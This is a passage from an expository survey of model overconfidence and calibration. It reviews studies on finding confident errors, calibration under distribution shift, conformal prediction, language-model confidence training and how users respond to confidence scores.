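Ordinary uncertainty sampling also rarely discovers errors that a model makes with high confidence, because it requests labels where the model's confidence is low. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, called these errors "unknown unknowns" and paid people to look for them.

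Their example is a company that keeps advertisements away from web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page. Then the classifier passes hate speech as harmless on only one page in 20,000. Someone checking pages at random would find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged for each page of hate speech wrongly passed. Checking the pages the classifier is least certain about would find more errors, but would miss the ones it made confidently.

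Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to submit web addresses that the classifier would get wrong. In the final design, workers immediately saw how the classifier had labeled each page, and other people checked the submissions. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. Earlier designs had worked less well. When workers could submit either kind of error, they mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers therefore created a separate task for each kind.

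The usual way to check is to sample equally from each confidence band. The table compares this method's yield with the game's for two classifiers.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors that the workers found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. A new model trained on some of the workers' cases could classify others, so the errors had something in common. The new model did poorly on the cases found by sampling, so the two methods were finding different kinds of mistakes.

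These percentages overstate how easy such errors are to find, because they count only the pages that workers chose to submit, not those they looked at and rejected. They also don't measure how often the classifier was wrong in ordinary use. Attenberg and colleagues do not settle how best to use the errors in training, and they warn that adding too many large mistakes can ruin a model, much as outliers distort a straight line fitted to data.

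Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for confident errors. Their method needs only a model's answers and confidence scores, plus a person who can label selected cases. It sorts the confident answers into groups with similar features and scores, then samples one case from each group. After that, it chooses which group to sample next by weighing how many errors it has found there against how uncertain it still is about the group's total. This works only if confident errors cluster and the available features can distinguish the clusters.

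One test used classifiers trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. A model can separate them by color alone, so it may confidently call a white dog a cat. The search used many of its labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few on white cats, which the model had seen in training. Three other tests used text, including one in which a model trained on electronics reviews was applied to book reviews.

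The search could label 20% of the confident answers. On the pictures, it lost less reward relative to an ideal search than random sampling or the usual active-learning strategy of choosing the least confident cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues report this loss as curves, not as a count of errors found, so their yields can't be compared with those of *Beat the Machine*. A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, combines the two approaches. Its method derives readable rules that approximate when a model is highly confident, then presents them to workers as a challenge.

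Finding confident errors doesn't prove overconfidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted every error with a score above 0.65, but a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 30% of its answers at 0.7. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) makes this objection and proposes a search for places where errors are more common than the scores imply. For a set of answers, the expected number is

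expected errors = Σ (1 − score)

If 1,000 answers each have a score of 0.95, about 50 should be wrong. If 150 were wrong, the scores would be too high by 0.1. The hate-speech classifier's errors at 100% confidence are evidence of overconfidence, because no errors are expected at that score.

### Questions about moral preferences

Sloman and colleagues simulated a learner that had a false theory of gambling and chose its own questions. Similar simulations exist for moral decisions. Researchers who want to know how someone would allocate a scarce kidney can show that person pairs of patients and ask which should receive it. People tire of such questions, so a learner that chooses informative pairs could save them time. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*.

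The learner assumed that the value of a patient to the person deciding is a weighted sum of features, such as years of life gained and number of dependents:

value = w₁ × x₁ + … + w_d × x_d

The learner asked between 5 and 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features. The researchers counted how often it predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people. One active method chose pairs that were hardest for the current model to separate. The other, a Bayesian method, used BALD.

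The researchers made the assumption false in three ways. Some simulated people gave a feature more weight when another was present. For example, dependents mattered more if the patient was young. Others used features that the learner couldn't see, and a third group followed a short series of if-then rules.

| Simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| A few interactions between many features | Can be more accurate after 30 questions |
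| A growing number of hidden features | Advantage shrinks |
| If-then rules, many features | Bayesian method slightly more accurate after 30 questions |
| If-then rules, few features | Similar or less accurate |

Small departures from the assumed form therefore left active learning ahead of random questions, while large ones usually removed its advantage and only sometimes made it worse. This is milder than the harm that Sloman and colleagues found, but they used a penalty that takes into account how certain the learner was of a wrong prediction. Keswani and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their learners may have been overconfident even where active learning was as accurate as random choice.

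Changes of mind could hurt performance more. In some simulations, the person switched to different weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did only as well as random questioning, or worse, because they were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

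The effect of inconsistent answers depended on their cause. If people had fixed weights but sometimes chose the wrong patient when two were close, the Bayesian method remained more accurate than asking random questions, but if the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which real participants departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on some repeated questions.

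### Calibration after active learning

A learner that selects the examples with the lowest confidence scores for labeling first uses only the order of the scores, so it would choose the same examples if every score were too high by the same amount. Overconfidence changes what the learner does only when it raises some scores more than others, or when the learner also uses the scores' absolute values, for example to decide when to stop.

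Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, measured both accuracy and calibration in image classifiers. In one test on handwritten digits, they multiplied the network's raw outputs by a different random factor for each image, then had the learner choose the images with the lowest resulting confidence. This learner ended up less accurate and worse calibrated than one using their own method. Random factors change the order of the confidence scores as well as making them inaccurate, so the experiment doesn't show that uniform overconfidence would do the same harm.

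The method first requests labels for the examples whose confidence scores are probably furthest from the truth. It can't measure the error on an unlabeled example directly, so it estimates it from labeled examples with similar scores. If those have scores around 0.9 but the model was right on only 70% of them, the estimated error is 0.2. When two examples have the same estimated error, the method picks the one with the lower score. Unlike uncertainty sampling, it can request a label for an example with a high score.

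Bui and colleagues report that their method gave lower calibration error and higher accuracy than other ways of choosing examples to label, across several settings on six image datasets, including ImageNet. But the method's estimate is reliable only if the model is right about equally often on labeled and unlabeled examples with the same score. This may not hold when most of the labeled examples are unusual.

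Another approach changes the training instead of the choice of examples. *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds a penalty for miscalibration when training a model that links pictures to text. On four image datasets, the model's expected calibration error was consistently lower than that of a learner that simply chose the most uncertain examples.

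Active learning is harder on unfamiliar data. Keswani and colleagues mention a 2023 study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, in which active learning could fail to beat random choice under distribution shift. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) examined uncertainty estimates under such a shift in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*. They trained models to predict properties of chemical compounds, leaving out every compound that contained fluorine or, in a separate test, iron. The table gives the average absolute errors of one type of neural network, in electronvolts (per atom for formation energy).

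| Property and missing element | Error on familiar compounds | Error on compounds with the missing element |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Formation energy, fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Band gap, iron | 0.155 | 0.171 |
| Band gap, fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 |

The researchers estimated uncertainty from the spread of predictions across several versions of a model. They calibrated this spread on familiar compounds, then let the learner request labels for the unfamiliar compounds with the largest spread. Choosing compounds by calibrated uncertainty generally required no less data than using uncalibrated estimates or choosing at random. The original estimates often described the uncertainty on unfamiliar compounds better than the calibrated ones. Random forests and another decision-tree method showed similar trends, so the problem was not confined to neural networks.

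An invented example shows how calibration can make overconfidence worse. Suppose the predictions typically spread by 0.07 on familiar compounds, where the typical error is 0.035. Calibration would halve every spread. On fluorine compounds, the predictions might spread by 0.6 when the typical error is 1.1, so halving the spread to 0.3 would understate the error even more. The compounds' ranking by spread would not change, so the learner would request the same labels as before.

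## Can overconfidence be detected or corrected when the data change?

With enough labeled examples of the new data, a developer can measure overconfidence and often correct it. Without labels, every method relies on an assumption about how the data have changed, because the right answers can differ even when the inputs and the model's outputs are the same.

The earlier cough example shows the difficulty. During an outbreak, when 20% of people were ill and 24% had a cough, a diagnostic program learned that someone with a cough has a 67% chance of being ill. Later, only 10.7% of the people it assesses have a cough. The outbreak may have receded, leaving only 1% of people ill. Or the clinic may have started testing more people without a cough, while those with a cough are as likely to be ill as before.

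| | More people without a cough | Outbreak has receded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a cough | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Program's score for "ill" when someone has a cough | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share of people with a cough who are ill | 67% | 7% |
| Program's overall accuracy | 92% | 90% |

The inputs and scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knows the old data perfectly, including the right answers, and knows how often each input occurs in the new data can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if assumptions about the shift determine p(y | x), the relation between inputs and right answers. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

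Under covariate shift, a developer can weight each old result by how common its kind of input is in the new data relative to the old, as in Sugiyama's weighted fit. This gives the right result when the clinic tests more people without a cough, but it cannot work for inputs that never occurred in the old data.

Under label shift, the symptoms of ill and healthy people stay the same. If 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough, then

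share with a cough = 0.1 + 0.7 × share who are ill

When 10.7% of the people tested have a cough, the calculation therefore implies that 1% are ill, which is correct if the outbreak has receded. In the other case, about 12% are ill, but the calculation still gives 1%.

Garg and colleagues also propose a method with a less explicit assumption. Using old labeled data, they choose a threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model was right 80% of the time and 80% of its scores were above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 65% of scores on the new data exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 65%. On new collections of ImageNet-style photographs, the best version of this estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for the model's average confidence after temperature scaling. When the pictures showed subgroups that were missing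 from the training data, the estimate's average error rose to between 7 and 18 points, depending on the image collection, which was still smaller than the 22 to 30 points for average confidence.

### One temperature for different data

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, so it assumes that scores on new data need the same correction as those on the old data. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the raw output for its chosen answer is always 3 higher than for the other. Its score is then always 0.95. If the model is right 80% of the time on the old data, a temperature of 2.16 lowers the score to 0.80 to match. The table shows the result of applying the same temperature to two new datasets.

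| | Old data | Harder new data | Easier new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Overconfidence before correction (points) | 15 | 35 | −3 |
| Overconfidence after correction | 0 | 20 | −18 |
| Temperature that would be correct | 2.2 | 7.4 | 0.8 |

The correction reduces the error on the harder data by less than half. On the easier data, it turns slight underconfidence into a large error.

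Tests on language models have also found both partial success and harm. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. They calibrated the models with similar multiple-choice questions in one condition and with Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, in the other. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), and its last column shows the results for CALM, their new training method.

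| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM, trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The temperature from Alpaca worsened calibration for two of the four models. With similar questions, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error for every model, and it did better than CALM on unfamiliar questions.

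CALM changes the model itself. One part of the training keeps the model's answers accurate, while another adjusts the loss so that the model spreads its probabilities more evenly over the possible answers. The second part doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't detect when the model's confidence is low enough. It assumes that the model is overconfident to begin with.

Along with the improvement, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama's average accuracy on five general tests fell by 5.8 points. Results for these two models also varied between training runs. On open-ended trivia, CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067 after training on a different trivia set, but it did not help OLMo.

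### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A developer can also look for inputs that differ from the training data and distrust the model's answers to them. But Kamath and colleagues found that a system that declines whatever looks unfamiliar gives up many right answers. The method can miss wrong answers to inputs that look familiar, too.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which chose answers from a fixed list, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. The detector measures the distance from the model's hidden state for a new text to its nearest hidden states for familiar texts. This distance was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some of the unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave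 confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled the familiar data.

The detector was much better at detecting a change in a whole stream of questions. After a switch to a new subject or new categories, it raised an alarm in at least 97% of simulated streams, usually within about a dozen questions. But when only how often each answer was correct changed, the individual questions still resembled earlier ones and the model was as confident as before, so detectors based on confidence or distance caught at most 1% of the changes.

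A simple count of the model's answers detected 95% to 99% of these changes after about 36 questions. It compared how often the model chose each answer in the last 50 questions with how often it had chosen it earlier. It also raised false alarms in 6% of unchanged streams for the smaller model and 10% for the larger, above the intended limit of 5%.

An alarm doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. In the test with changed frequencies, the smaller model was right more often than on the familiar data, because the new questions were easier. Responding to every alarm with a stricter threshold, so that the model answered fewer questions, had mixed results. The share of streams in which more than 10% of the smaller model's answers were wrong fell from 98% to 44% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but rose from 20% to 38% on customer requests with new categories.

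### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and score with a set of answers that should contain the right one. To build sets that contain it at least 90% of the time, a developer takes 99 labeled questions and calculates, for each,

error score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right answer)

The developer sorts these from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cutoff. If it is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. A model that gives three answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would therefore return the first two. In general, with n labeled questions and a permitted failure rate α, the cutoff is the error score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and

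P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the new question could equally well have been any of the labeled ones. Its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If the model often gives right answers a very low probability, the cutoff rises and the sets become larger.

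The guarantee is an average over all questions. A 90% guarantee could hold with sets that contain the right answer to 98% of easy questions and 82% of equally common hard ones. It also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single answer, which are the ones that software can act on. Saeed and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 10% and let a system answer only if its set contained exactly one option. On shifted questions, 24.5% of the smaller model's answers and 12.1% of the larger model's were wrong. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because the data had changed and the guarantee doesn't limit errors among the answered questions. Conformal prediction also can't add an answer that isn't on the list. After the researchers removed the right option, the smaller model still answered 64% of the questions under this rule, and the larger model answered 73%.

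A reweighted version extends the guarantee to covariate shift. Suppose 10% of the old questions were long, but half of the new ones are. If the sets contain the right answer for 92% of short questions and 72% of long ones, overall coverage falls from 90% to 82%. Reweighting counts each short question in the labeled data as 0.56 of a question and each long one as 5, then raises the cutoff until the sets contain the right answer for 90% of the weighted total.

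Reweighting the labeled questions requires the correct weights, which a developer usually has to estimate from the unlabeled inputs. It also requires that the right answers to each type of question have not changed. The new estimate is less precise, because with these weights 100 labeled questions provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. If a type of question was rare enough in the old data, its weight is so large that the method has to include every possible answer.

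Other methods directly limit the error rate on the questions a system answers. Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds on labeled data, from the strictest to the most permissive, and kept the last one before the upper confidence limit on the error rate exceeded 10%. Their guarantee holds for data similar to that labeled data, and they note that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

They then counted how many of 27 tests on shifted data, from three training runs and nine datasets, had an error rate above 10%.

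| Rule for answering | Tests above 10% error (0.6B / 4B model) | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with one option | 14 / 9 | 54% / 74% |
| Highest probability, tested threshold | 15 / 5 | 43% / 56% |
| Learned score, tested threshold | 5 / 3 | 38% / 56% |

The learned score predicts errors from several features, including the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. Including the number of options probably helps because a probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with 77. For the larger model, the learned score exceeded the limit slightly less often than the highest probability did, while answering about as many questions. Part of its advantage over the conformal sets came from answering fewer questions.

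### Tempered posteriors

Tempering makes a Bayesian model less certain by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1, the learning rate in the earlier polynomial example. For one parameter and many observations, this divides the posterior variance by w. The tempered posterior variance matches the actual variance of the estimate when w = V / J, where V and J are the curvature and variance defined earlier. In the example where the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 3, V is 1 and J is 9, so w should be 1/9. The 95% interval then contains the true average 95% of the time instead of 49%. An analyst can estimate V and J from the data without knowing the true distribution.

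This rule corrects the uncertainty for data like those the model has already seen. For the straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, it gives a w of about 0.94. The interval for the predicted average at x = 3 widens from ±0.51 to ±0.53, but the prediction is still 6.75 too low. The interval would include the true value only if w were much lower, and nothing in the data between 0 and 1 would lead an analyst to choose such a value.

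### Training a language model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a language model for accurate confidence as well as for right answers. *CALIBER* uses the reward

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − target)²

For confidence stated after an answer, the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time on questions like this one, its average reward is highest when it states 0.7, and exaggerating lowers it. The method also has the model state a confidence before it starts to reason. The target is then the share of several attempts at the same question that succeed, because the outcome of this attempt isn't known yet.

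The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The table compares the ECE of the confidence these models stated after answering with that of models rewarded only for right answers.

| Test set | 7B, answers only | 7B, answers and confidence | 30B, answers only | 30B, answers and confidence | 30B accuracy |
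|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 82% |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 5% |

Much of the improvement carried over to subjects that were not in the training data. But on SimpleQA, if the 30B model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was about 45%, nine times its accuracy. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the remaining error, because the 30B model was about equally accurate on GPQA and TriviaQA but its calibration error was more than four times as large on TriviaQA.

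Better calibration also didn't always make the scores better at identifying wrong answers. On GPQA, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.585 and its Brier score was 0.246. Assigning every answer a confidence of 38%, the model's average accuracy, would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.236, but that requires having measured its accuracy on GPQA first.

Swapping the targets of the two confidence statements raised the calibration error on all three unfamiliar sets for both models. For the 30B model, it rose from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA.

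### Using agreement instead of right answers

Sampling several answers to the same question gives an estimate of confidence without labels, but doing this for every question takes a lot of computation. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample only two answers to each of a few hundred unlabeled questions and record whether they agree. A single pair is weak evidence about its question, but if answers with similar features agree in 70 of 100 pairs, a new answer with those features gets a confidence of about 0.7. Once the method has learned this relation between features and agreement, it needs only one answer to each new question.

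They tested the method on nine reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families. In three tests, the calibration questions differed from the test questions in language, in the source of the mathematics problems, or in the source of the factual questions. The table gives the average ECE.

| What changed | Token probability | Learned from agreement | Token probability adjusted by agreement |
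|---|---|---|---|
| Language of mathematics problems | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| Source of mathematics problems | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.140 |
| Source of factual questions | 0.290 | 0.157 | 0.180 |

A score learned from the model's hidden state had a lower error than token probability in all three tests, though only barely when the source of the mathematics problems changed. In that test, the simpler method of adjusting token probability made calibration worse.

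The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it concerns how well the score predicts agreement. It says nothing directly about correctness, and it lapses when the data change. Zollo and colleagues show that the error can have two sources:

calibration error ≤ error in predicting agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy

If a model repeats its answer 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, a perfect prediction of agreement is still 30 points too high as an estimate of accuracy. The method therefore relies on agreement tracking accuracy. However, a developer can repeat the procedure on the new questions without labeling any. The average ECE was lower when the unlabeled questions came from the same source as the test than after a change of source, at 0.046 on mathematics problems and 0.119 on factual questions.

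### Predicting whether a new agent will succeed

Confidence scores can also come from a separate model that monitors another system. Cao (2026) studied a predictor that reads a coding agent's first steps and estimates whether the agent will succeed (*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*). If the predictor is at least 95% confident of either outcome, an evaluator can stop the run early to save money. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time and tested it on a tenth, using 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

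Predictions of success remained fairly reliable, with an average confidence of 96.6% and about 95% correct. Predictions of failure were overconfident by 11 points, but this falls to about 4 points without the 25 predictions that one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, would fail. All 25 were wrong because the test data recorded every one of its runs as a success.

The errors for some agents were also larger than the average. When the predictor expected GPT-5 mini to succeed, it was right only 78% of the time and overconfident by 19 points. Correcting for that agent's actual success rate, which an evaluator wouldn't normally know in advance, reduced the error only to 14 points. The error persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the sample of tasks and the threshold. Predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail were also persistently too confident, by about 11 points after the same correction.

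The errors were smaller for most agents, and Cao tested for large differences between agents in general but did not find them. The two persistent errors did not reappear on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. This is only weak evidence that they were specific to the first benchmark, because the predictor's confidence on TerminalBench never rose high enough for it to predict that GPT-5 mini would succeed.

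### Labeling a sample of the new data

The most direct check is to label some of the new data and compare accuracy with confidence. A few labels are enough to detect a large error. In the clinic example, a random sample of 100 people would include about 11 with a cough. About seven of those 11 would be ill if only the mix of people had changed, but only about one would be if the outbreak had receded.

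Smaller errors need more. If a system has a true accuracy of a on some group of answers and someone checks n of them at random, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[ a × (1 − a) / n ]

| Answers checked | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,600 | ±2 points |

Suppose someone checks 100 answers that the system gave with 0.8 confidence. If 74 are right, chance could explain the shortfall, but if 65 are right, it almost certainly can't. An 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence requires about 140 checked answers if the system's true accuracy on such answers is 70%, and about 530 if it is 75%.

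These numbers apply to each score band or subgroup that the developer wants to judge separately. If software acts only on answers scored above 0.95, the sample should come from those answers. Even if 100 of them are all right, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. To show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the developer can find at most five errors in 100 answers, and to show that it is below 5%, at most one. Saeed and colleagues ran into this limit when they set the permitted error rate at 5% and certified thresholds on familiar data alone. Most runs produced no acceptable threshold, so the system answered almost nothing.

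The most useful subgroups are those where a particular assumption might fail or a mistake would do serious harm. They include cases from a new source, language or type of user, questions that may have no right answer, and the cases where the system gives a particular important answer. For example, the clinic's program was right 90% of the time after the outbreak, but only 7% of its diagnoses of illness were correct.

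A random sample may contain too few cases from a small group. If 5% of questions are in Spanish, a sample of 400 will include about 20, with a margin of error of ±18 points. Taking 100 Spanish questions and 300 others instead reduces the Spanish margin to ±8 points. When the developer combines the results, the Spanish questions should count for 5% of the total. The overall margin then rises only from ±3.9 to ±4.3 points.

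Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If ten subgroups are all well calibrated and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. It is better to choose a few important subgroups in advance and to draw a fresh sample when another looks suspicious.

How the labels are collected matters as much as their number. If people review only the answers that score below a threshold, their corrections provide no direct evidence about the answers above it. User complaints overrepresent errors that are easy to notice. If the developer deliberately samples unusual cases, the estimate needs weights like those used in active learning.

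A developer can use part of the labeled sample to correct the scores and the rest to test the correction. A few hundred labels are usually enough to choose a temperature, which is a single number, but too few to estimate accuracy separately in many narrow score bands. Saeed and colleagues used 160 labeled questions from each new source to choose a new threshold after retraining their models. On customer requests with new categories, the models could then answer 45% and 67% of the questions with error rates below 5%. On financial news, the smaller model answered only about five of 400 test questions and got two wrong. That is too few answers to estimate its error rate precisely, even though the researchers had labeled every test question.

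## What happens when people and programs act on an overstated score?

An overstated score does harm when it changes what a person or program does. Suppose a program gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining. The average gain from an answer with probability p of being right is 5p − 4, so by Chow's rule the program should answer only when p is above 0.8. A score of 0.9 implies an average gain of 0.5 points, so the program answers. But if only 60% of answers with that score are right, the program loses an average of 1 point on each.

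A large error in the score can be harmless if the score and the true accuracy are on the same side of the threshold for answering. If answers scored at 0.7 are right half the time, the program declines them anyway, so the 20-point error has no effect. If answers scored at 0.95 are right 85% of the time, the program should still answer, though it gains an average of 0.25 per answer instead of the 0.75 the scores imply.

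Overstated scores can also go unnoticed among accurate ones. Suppose a program gains one point for each right answer and loses four for each wrong one. Most of the answers it scores at 0.9 come from sources where 90% are right, but some come from a new source where only 60% are right. On average, each answer from the new source cancels the gain from two of the others, so the program loses points overall once the new source supplies more than a third of these answers.

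### One threshold for two kinds of question

When the question-answering system that Kamath and colleagues tested gave an answer a score of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on others. Its accuracy at that score on a mixture of the two therefore depends on the share of each. If a wrong answer now loses 1.5 points, answering raises the expected score only when accuracy is above 60%.

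| Share of familiar questions among answers at 0.6 | Accuracy | Average gain from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.5% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 48.5% | −0.29 |

Answering gains points on average as long as familiar questions make up more than 43% of the total. If a developer set the threshold when most questions were familiar, the system would start losing points once that share fell below 43%, even if it was as accurate as before on each kind of question.

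No single threshold works well even when the mix stays the same. With 50 questions of each kind, a program gains about 6 points if it answers everything at 0.6, none if it declines everything, and 25 if it answers only the familiar questions. To answer only the familiar ones, it has to detect which kind each question is, and its developer needs labeled answers to both kinds to set a separate threshold for each.

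### What users believe after reading an explanation

People who use a chatbot usually see an answer and an explanation, but no score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well users can judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia.

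| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, users with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, users with adjusted explanations | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, users with default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, users with adjusted explanations | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

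With default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities were much more informative. On the multiple-choice questions, users mostly erred by being overconfident in the model. The choice of questions exaggerates this error somewhat, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the chosen questions right, compared with 63% of the full collection.

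For the adjusted explanations, the researchers varied the length and prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Users' estimates were higher when the model wrote that it was more sure. Longer explanations also made users more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The models did not choose the wording to match their confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated a match afterward by discarding every estimate where the wording and the confidence disagreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept estimates for "not sure" explanations only if the model's probability was at most 0.65, and for "sure" explanations only if it was above 0.75. They picked the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. GPT-3.5's average ECE across all the cutoffs they tried was 0.203, still lower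 than with default explanations.

Users' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one, but it could help a user who can decline to answer, look the answer up or ask an expert.

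### Showing people the score

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people who did not work in medicine judged eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. All of them could follow links and search the web. One group saw no measure of the model's uncertainty, and the other three groups each saw a different one.

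| Uncertainty display | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One number for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| A number for each step of reasoning | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Shading on each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

Showing uncertainty did not improve decisions. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Each group gave 384 answers, so the margin of error on a difference is about ±7 points if the answers are independent. Showing the single number may therefore not have lowered accuracy, but it probably did not raise it by more than about 3 points.

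People who saw the single number accepted 77% of the model's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% for people who saw no uncertainty estimate. There is no sign that the number helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did make them less confident in their own answers. The shading was darker on words to which the model had given a low probability, yet people who saw it agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty estimate. People who saw a number for each step clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

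Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test the kind of score that models typically produce, so they did not select answers with accurate scores. They suggest that overconfident scores may partly explain the lack of improvement. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that people would ignore an accurate score. It also used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model.

A general warning conveys little about whether a particular answer is reliable. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered people's trust in the models but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on them.

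### After a run of confident mistakes

People who learn whether the answers were right can adjust, unlike a program with a fixed threshold. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

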